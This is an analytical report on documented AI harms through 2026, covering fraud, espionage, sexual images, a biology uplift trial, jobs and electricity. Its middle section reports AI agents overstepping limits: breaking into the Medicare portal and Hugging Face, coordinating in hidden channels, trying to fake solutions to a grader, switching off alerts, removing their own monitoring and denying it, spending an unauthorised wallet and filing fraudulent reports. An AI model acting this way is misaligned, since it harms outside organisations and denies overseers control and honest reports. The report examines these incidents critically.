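Even if OpenAI's numbers were exact, they would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness. Some people are psychotic or suicidal in any given week whether or not they use a chatbot, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use one. People in distress may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot, particularly at night or when they have nobody else to talk to. Distress would then be more common among heavy users even if the conversations were harmless or helpful. To find out whether chatbots cause illness,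 researchers would have to follow similar people who do and don't use them, starting before symptoms appear. OpenAI's estimate is more useful for showing how many people could be affected. If ChatGPT made matters worse for 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

### Fraud

The FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time in 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Those losses were about 4% of the total reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center that year. They averaged about $40,000 per complaint, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

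Investment scams accounted for 71% of the money lost. Criminals can use a chatbot to hold thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently, or they can make a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment. Calls that imitate the voice of a relative in trouble cost victims just over $5 million, less than 1% of the total.

The $893 million figure covers only schemes that refer to AI, according to the trade publication PPC Land. It leaves out victims who didn't realise they were talking to a chatbot and those who were too embarrassed to complain. The FBI thinks that many victims of investment scams don't know how far AI was involved. But the total also includes each victim's whole loss, even if AI only corrected the spelling in a scam that would have worked without it. AI could therefore have added much more or much less than $893 million to fraud losses. The FBI didn't use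 the category in earlier years, so there is no trend to report.

### Espionage and violence

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They got into a small number of them. Anthropic was confident that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers, who had persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security work. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the campaign, with people making a few important decisions. Claude also made things up, and sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

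The basic account is believable because Anthropic was admitting that its safeguards had failed. The 80–90% figure is harder to assess because Anthropic named no victims and published few technical details. Anthropic also sells AI agents, so it may benefit when people hear how capable they are. People chose the targets in this case, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation.

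Two other lawsuits, whose claims are unproven, concern shootings. In May 2026 the family of a man killed at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, accusing the company of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. The Florida family has to show that the chatbot's answers made a difference. British Columbia's claim depends more on what OpenAI knew and whether it had a duty to tell anyone, so it could succeed even if ChatGPT never gave the attacker any useful help.

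### Sexual images

The largest documented case of sexual images made without consent is probably the one involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. X restricted the feature in January 2026 after an international outcry.

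The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results to the 4.6 million that Grok had posted. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could change it by about a fifth in either direction.

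The images clearly did harm, because they were public and some of the women in them complained. The number of victims is much less certain. The researchers didn't look at users' requests, so they couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. Some of the 3 million images were also presumably versions of the same photograph. But even if only one image in 100 showed a real person who had not agreed to it, that would be 30,000 such images in less than two weeks.

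### Counting incidents

Several organisations try to count harmful events of every kind. The best-known list, the AI Incident Database, collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares it with a newer monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

| Source | How it finds cases | Count |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors review submissions, mostly news stories | 233 in 2024, 362 in 2025 |
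| OECD monitor | Software searches the news in many languages | About 326 a month on average, with a peak of 435 in January 2026 |
| FBI | Victims file complaints that mention AI | 22,364 in 2025, in cybercrime alone |

The OECD finds nearly as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database finds in a year, so the totals depend at least as much on how incidents are counted as on how many occur. Complaints made to the FBI suggest that both lists miss the great majority of ordinary crimes, which never become news.

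The AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that the number then rose by about 50% a year until 2024. The 2025 total was 55% higher than the 2024 total. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI did 55% more harm, because the database includes only events that somebody reports. Suppose that 1,000 harmful events took place in each of two years, and that journalists covered 23% of them in the first year and 36% in the second. The count would rise from 230 to 360, close to the actual increase, even though the number of harmful events stayed the same.

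Journalists very likely paid more attention to AI in 2025. Chatbots were in the news all year, and after the first lawsuits over suicides, reporters and relatives knew to look at the chat history when someone died. But later cases can also be undercounted, because the fiftieth similar case gets less coverage than the first. The database's editors rely heavily on English-language media, so they will miss more incidents outside English-speaking countries. They also keep adding cases to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so the total for 2025 may still change.

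Some of the increase is almost certainly real, because far more people use AI than in 2022 and many of the recent harms were impossible or difficult before. But the counts can't show how much of it is real. They also give every entry equal weight, whether it covers one embarrassing chatbot mistake or millions of images. Measures of one kind of harm, such as the FBI's, would be a better guide to whether AI is becoming more harmful, once several years of them exist.

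### The biology trial

One of the most feared harms is that a chatbot might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but that knowledge may not help a beginner much with the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory.

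They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

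| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Core sequence: actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, the first task in the sequence | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in two months. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for similar people is unlikely to be above about 13%, less than half of what the forecasters expected.

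The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or raising it to 2.6 times that. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. This uncertainty matters because the crime could kill a great many people, and doubling even a very small chance of success would be serious if enough people tried.

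Other results suggested that AI helped a little. The group with AI finished growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times for a typical task, but its range of uncertainty included no improvement. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less convincing than one they had planned.

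The participants' experience suggests why AI didn't help more. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner had little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

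The trial did not test trained biologists, who could recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, or the much more capable models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But they also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. They provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants could do the stages separately without having to combine them.

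## What harm have AI agents done by going beyond their instructions?

People chose the targets in the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, but in 2026 AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Most were running inside the companies that built them, during training or tests, and often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. The damage outsiders can confirm is fairly small. Agents saw some non-public data and took over some servers, and their makers and victims then spent a lot of time and money finding out what had happened.

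### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. It then turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It got past the site's access controls and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

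OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government commissioned its own review, after which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects "minor".

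The government was angrier about how it found out. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while checking billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia's address for public tips, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public learned of the breach later that month, when the government announced it, as reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

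Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this was a mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. If so, other victims may not know they were affected, and the number of known cases depends heavily on how hard AI companies look for them.

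### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent in the benchmark has to break into a piece of practice software by using a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some agents had impossible tasks because the specified flaw could not be used to break in, which the benchmark's designers had not realised.

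Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how agents, usually those with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. The agents noticed traces of other agents in software they all shared and started leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some agents gave others assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

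Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the agents had run their own code on 41 of the servers that handle Hugging Face's datasets.

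OpenAI could have acted sooner. According to its technical report, its agents were already using the same shared software to communicate in May, and they caused an outage inside the company in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside companies' systems.

#### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of starting to cooperate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got the answer and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fake a legitimate solution or hide the evidence. Early accounts had said instead that the agents were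 looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's data, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

OpenAI had apparently never built the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, without attacking anyone.

This account is more convincing than the early one because it explains why the agents carried on after they had the answers. It is based on the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Three people could not read that much, so they relied on AI agents to read it, though they describe these as often unreliable. The agents being studied had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI set the period the three could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important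 to their conclusions without their disclosing it in the report.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the breaches to failures in its testing environment.

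The news site The Information first reported Meta's case and identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta confirmed the report in August and said that Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models, had given the model internet access by mistake. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service and changed that company's internal systems. Meta has not named the company or explained what changed, so outsiders can't judge the damage. Google has also acknowledged an incident. Tom's Guide reports that Google, too, blamed a test environment left connected to the internet by mistake.

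### Other cases at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a public page of incidents. It listed 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The table gives three incidents from that article and two from *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026), published a few days later.

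| Date in 2026 | What the agent was doing | What it did without permission |
|---|---|---|
| June | Research | Downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first refused it |
| 26 June | A task in a test | Paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it |
| 3 October | Repairing a testing system | Switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team |
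| 6 October | Copying code from another project | Removed its own monitoring software, then told a programmer that it had not |
| 6 October | Grading another AI model | Tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found |

The written reasoning of the agent that took the hospital data and the one that spent the cryptocurrency included doubts about whether they should, but both went ahead. The second agent's reasoning described the money as "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have taken it. OpenAI says the money was in a test wallet, so the sum may have been trivial.

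The October cases are harder to explain. The agent that switched off the alerts had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app, and it apparently applied this instruction far too broadly. OpenAI says it doesn't know whether its agents were just overzealous or tend to evade monitoring. Overzealousness doesn't easily explain the false denial, although an agent that had lost track of what it removed might have said the same thing.

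Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, a case the company had not disclosed itself (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

### What did the damage amount to?

No public evidence links any of these incidents to a death, an injury or the exposure of a patient's record. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the files it offers the public. By this measure, the agents have done much less harm than people have done by using AI to commit fraud and make sexual images.

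The largest known cost is the clean-up, and OpenAI is paying most of it. In the week before the Australian hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, on searching its records for further incidents, as Information Age reports. Most of the victims' costs are unpublished, but some of their work is known. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Services Australia's analysts worked overnight. Some of OpenAI's agents used public wiki pages as message boards, which people then had to clean up.

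These incidents could have done more harm than they did. Many developers build products from files on Hugging Face, so tampering with a popular file could have caused harm well beyond one company. The agent on the Medicare server could read internal files and create new ones, but it did little harm, partly because it was only looking for statistics.

### Misaligned agents or badly configured tests?

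AI researchers call an agent misaligned when it acts in ways its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage. Anthropic, Meta and Google instead emphasise mistakes in setting up their tests.

A configuration mistake explains how an agent could reach a real company, but not why the agent attacked it. If the agent was taking part in a hacking exercise, breaking in was presumably its assignment, and it may have mistaken everything it could reach for part of the exercise. That would still be a serious mistake, since a competent human tester would check whose system it was, but it would be different from knowingly breaking a rule.

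That defence doesn't work for Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. It works even less well for Medicare, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. It was doing research, and when one website blocked it, it broke into another. OpenAI's set-up was also at fault, because the company had given an agent without the usual safeguards access to the live internet. Both explanations are therefore true in OpenAI's cases. The innocent explanation is more plausible for Anthropic, Meta and Google, but confirming it would require records of what their models took their targets to be.

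Training may be the underlying cause. Developers reward a model when an automated grader marks its work as correct, so a model can be rewarded for cheating that the grader misses. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in September that this probably happened with OpenAI's agents. The hospital case offers some support, because OpenAI's grader marked some of that agent's responses as correct and did not consistently flag its behaviour as a problem. Wijk and colleagues could not test this explanation because their remit excluded earlier incidents in training. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for investigators to have access to training data.

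An agent can do this kind of harm without hostile aims. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Experts interviewed by Reuters said the incidents did not show machines developing a will of their own, according to a summary by Kagi News (2026). One of them, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, was more worried that agents would find unexpected ways to pursue the goals people give them.

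### How often does this happen?

In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), for a total of 19 actions. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between about 4% and 14%.

The 8% break-in rate can't be applied to ordinary AI sessions, because an experiment designed to find bad behaviour favours conditions in which it might occur. The rate also depends on the model, the task, the tools and the safeguards. Most people use AI for short exchanges that they read as they go. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, says that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background of a chat, but that the risk rises dramatically when someone gives it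 a long, difficult task and walks away.

OpenAI's own search suggests a far lower rate, but one that is probably as misleading as the 8%. The search covered billions of runs, and by late September the company had notified more than 100 organisations. Even 200 organisations in two billion runs would be only one for every ten million runs. But many of those runs may have had no way of reaching an outside system, the search was unfinished, and one organisation may have suffered many intrusions. To get a reliable rate for ordinary use, someone would have to check what agents did during ordinary work.

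There are only scattered reports of AI agents doing harm by going beyond their instructions. In one, an AI coding assistant opened a file of company passwords and sent the contents to an outside AI service in ten sessions over three weeks. The project's instructions had directed it to that file for a different item, so people share the blame. But when the file was missing from a new copy of the project, the assistant searched more widely and exposed more passwords. The case comes from NordLayer, a security company, and appears in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*.

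Manifold Security, which sells protection against such incidents, counted 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days and that only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether newer models behave better than older ones.

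### Pauses, inquiries and penalties

The incidents interrupted work at two leading companies. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

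OpenAI paused again in September, this time including testing and other use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) attributed the pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

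The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reports that OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Cancelling a flagship product shortly before a stock offering is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than a public apology. But the cancellation protects only outside users, and the two agents that interfered with monitoring in October were doing coding work inside OpenAI.

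In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, though people sometimes connect the two.

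Australia has gone furthest. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, though it has not published the full report. It plans to create a regulator that could fine AI companies for breaching safety rules or failing to report incidents quickly. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm.

OpenAI will probably not be punished for the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article also states that the agent broke no current law, but the police did not give that as their reason, and Albanese avoided the question when a reporter asked him. No court has had to decide whether a company commits a crime when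 its agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter.

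## What have these systems cost workers and electricity customers?

AI can also cost people money when it works as intended. An employer may use it instead of hiring someone, and the data centres that run it may push up the price of electricity. Lists of incidents leave out both kinds of loss, because a graduate who doesn't get an interview seldom knows why, and electricity bills don't show how much data centres add. Economists have to estimate these costs by working out what would have happened without AI.

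### How to separate AI from everything else

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to measure because any of three other changes could have reduced hiring in the same years. When it came out, US interest rates had been rising since March 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and many office workers had started working from home.

Researchers usually measure AI's effect on employment by comparing occupations. They estimate how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or greatly speed up, and call this the occupation's exposure to AI. Software developers, for example, are highly exposed, while janitors are not. They then compare how employment changed in more and less exposed occupations after November 2022. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, cancels out.

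Interest rates or remote work could still distort the result if they affected AI-exposed occupations more than others. Researchers therefore compare occupations that are similarly affected by both but differ in their exposure to AI. This works poorly when few such occupations exist.

### The 19% gap

The best-known results come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

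Young workers did worse. Employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had also grown by 10%. This doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

The more exposed occupations employed about 57% of workers in this age group at the start. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, the changes were roughly as follows:

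| Jobs held by people aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 57 | 51 |
| Less exposed occupations | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Such a gap can appear even if nobody is out of work. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have joined the exposed one join the other instead. The exposed occupation then employs 90 and the other 110, a gap of 18%. The payroll records don't show how many people changed their plans in this way, but growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline.

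Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, so a general decline in those occupations probably does not explain the fall. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while young people's employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is the strongest reason to suspect AI in particular, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce it.

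### Interest rates, education and over-hiring

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
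| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the true figure could plausibly range from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. It is hard to say which estimate is best. If the pandemic damaged graduates' education and made them less attractive to employers, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. But language models are particularly good at textbook knowledge, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth, which leaves few good comparisons.

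Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of the earlier changes. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations grew much faster than in the least exposed until mid-2020, then lost that lead. By November 2022 the two were back to about where they had stood in 2018–19. If firms had only been correcting their over-hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. Excluding computer occupations or technology firms also barely changed the results.

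A bigger problem is that ADP's clients don't represent the whole economy. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large census survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. Results from the two sources were very similar for professional, information and financial services, and differed most for education, health and public administration. So the 19% figure is better evidence about office jobs at established firms than about young Americans in general.

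Government records offer some independent support. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that early-career employment fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because employers hired fewer people aged 22–24. These records cover far more employers than ADP's data, but they identify only a worker's industry, not their job.

### The case for remote work

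Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that economists have blamed AI too quickly. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77). Researchers who look only at AI could therefore mistake the effect of remote work for that of AI.

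Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners, because they need supervision and learn partly by sitting near people who know the job. If supervision and this kind of learning are harder at a distance, firms have more reason to hire experienced workers.

When Lambert and Schindler examined remote work and AI exposure separately, each predicted a smaller share of junior workers among new hires. When they included both, the estimate for remote work fell only from 1.7 to 1.4 percentage points for a typical difference between occupations, while the estimate for AI fell from 1.3 to 0.4. Differences in measurement quality might explain this result, because they measured remote work from real job advertisements, while AI exposure is a guess about what the technology could do, and this kind of analysis tends to attribute more of the effect to the better-measured influence. They tested this with simulations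 and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to account for the result.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles, or because one study defined "junior" by job level and the other by age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work can't be the whole explanation for those jobs.

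The economist David Deming suggests in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the two causes, remote work and AI, are connected. He argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate tasks that people could hand over digitally, and that a language model can take on such tasks. He also points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started it.

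### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026), the economists Fairlie and Wu reported in September 2026 that they had found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. Even so, the entry-level share of job postings fell from 43.4% in March 2023 to 38.6% in March 2026, according to ZipRecruiter figures in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that unemployment has risen over three years among young graduates, but also among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI. A general reluctance to hire would explain this pattern better than AI does.

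Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the 19% gap, because someone who wanted to be a programmer but becomes a sales assistant widens the gap without being unemployed. Someone who stays at university because there are no jobs isn't unemployed either. Both may still have lost a good deal of pay and training.

Lambert and Schindler's result is only partly compatible with it. Remote work could have started the decline in junior hiring, and AI could have added to the decline later in the jobs it can most easily automate. Lambert and Schindler say their data end in 2025 and don't rule out large effects from AI, but the two teams disagree about how much AI had contributed by then. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office occupations, though the size of the reduction is uncertain and quite possibly well below 19%.

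Research from the autumn of 2026 is similarly mixed. Rost and Stephany describe an October International Monetary Fund study of 110 economies that found job advertisements had declined in AI-exposed occupations relative to others. The decline was not significantly larger for junior jobs. A German study from the same month found no significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after accounting for remote work and the recession.

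Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. Among firms whose revenue was falling and expected to keep falling, 42% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 29% of firms with steadier or mixed results. Struggling firms may be turning to AI to save money, or their managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

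Other evidence points in the opposite direction. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms, which found that entry-level employment at the heaviest spenders on AI grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. But successful firms can afford both more software and more staff, so AI may not have caused the growth. These firms may also have taken business from competitors that then hired fewer people.

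### Freelance writers and programmers

Freelance work offers more direct evidence of loss. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research that found a drop of about 21% in freelance job postings for writing and programming, two things language models do well. Clients can quickly stop buying this work without dismissing anyone, so an effect should appear here sooner than in payrolls. These freelancers also worked remotely long before the pandemic, so the move to remote work is a less likely cause of the drop.

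Freelancers' income may have fallen by less than the 21% fall in postings if the remaining jobs were larger, or by more if more freelancers were competing for them at lower prices. The fall in postings is also weak evidence about employed programmers, who do much besides writing code to order.

### Electricity

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or roughly 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). In 2025 they used about 485 terawatt-hours, 17% more. These totals include electricity for ordinary websites, video and company databases as well as AI.

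Companies don't publish enough to show what share of data centres' electricity AI uses. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated it in the journal Joule in 2025 from the number of AI chips that manufacturers could produce. He put it at up to a fifth in 2024 and possibly almost half by the end of 2025. The estimate depends on how heavily the chips are used, which outsiders can't observe.

Data centres are concentrated in a few places, so their 1.5% share of worldwide electricity use has little bearing on household bills. The best evidence of higher bills comes from PJM, the electricity market that serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, and customers eventually cover the cost. These payments came to $14.7 billion for the year beginning in June 2025, up from $2.2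 billion the year before.

The auction would have cost $9.3 billion less without existing and planned data centres, according to Monitoring Analytics, the market's independent monitor. The increase was so large because every plant receives the same price, including those built decades ago, so extra demand raises the cost of all capacity, not just new capacity. Pew Research Center reported in October 2025 that the average household bill was expected to rise by $18 a month in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio as a result. Even without data centres, the auction would have cost more than twice the previous year's total, partly because old power plants were closing. Data centres were therefore the largest cause of the increase but not the only one, and AI accounts for only some of their demand.

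New customers can also make electricity cheaper. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, because the wires cost about the same however much power flows through them. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, so they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. A data centre that used another 250 million kilowatt-hours would reduce this charge to 8 cents if the grid needed no new equipment. If the grid needed new lines costing $40 million a year, and all customers shared the cost, the charge would rise to 11.2 cents.

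Wiser and colleagues (2025), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, found that US states where electricity demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. But many of those grids presumably had spare capacity, and the period ended before PJM's new prices reached customers. Where supply is already short, as in PJM, the saving from spreading the cost of wires over more sales can be much smaller than the rise in the price of power.

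Regulators can make data centres pay for more of the equipment they need. In 2025 Ohio approved rules requiring large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The rules protect households from paying for lines built for a data centre that never opens or soon closes, but they don't lower the price that PJM's auctions set for everyone.

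## Does the record so far show how dangerous human-level AI is?

A harm is evidence about human-level AI only if the system involved was at human level. People disagree about whether or when AI reached that level, so they can accept the same list of harms and still disagree about what it shows.

### Which harms count?

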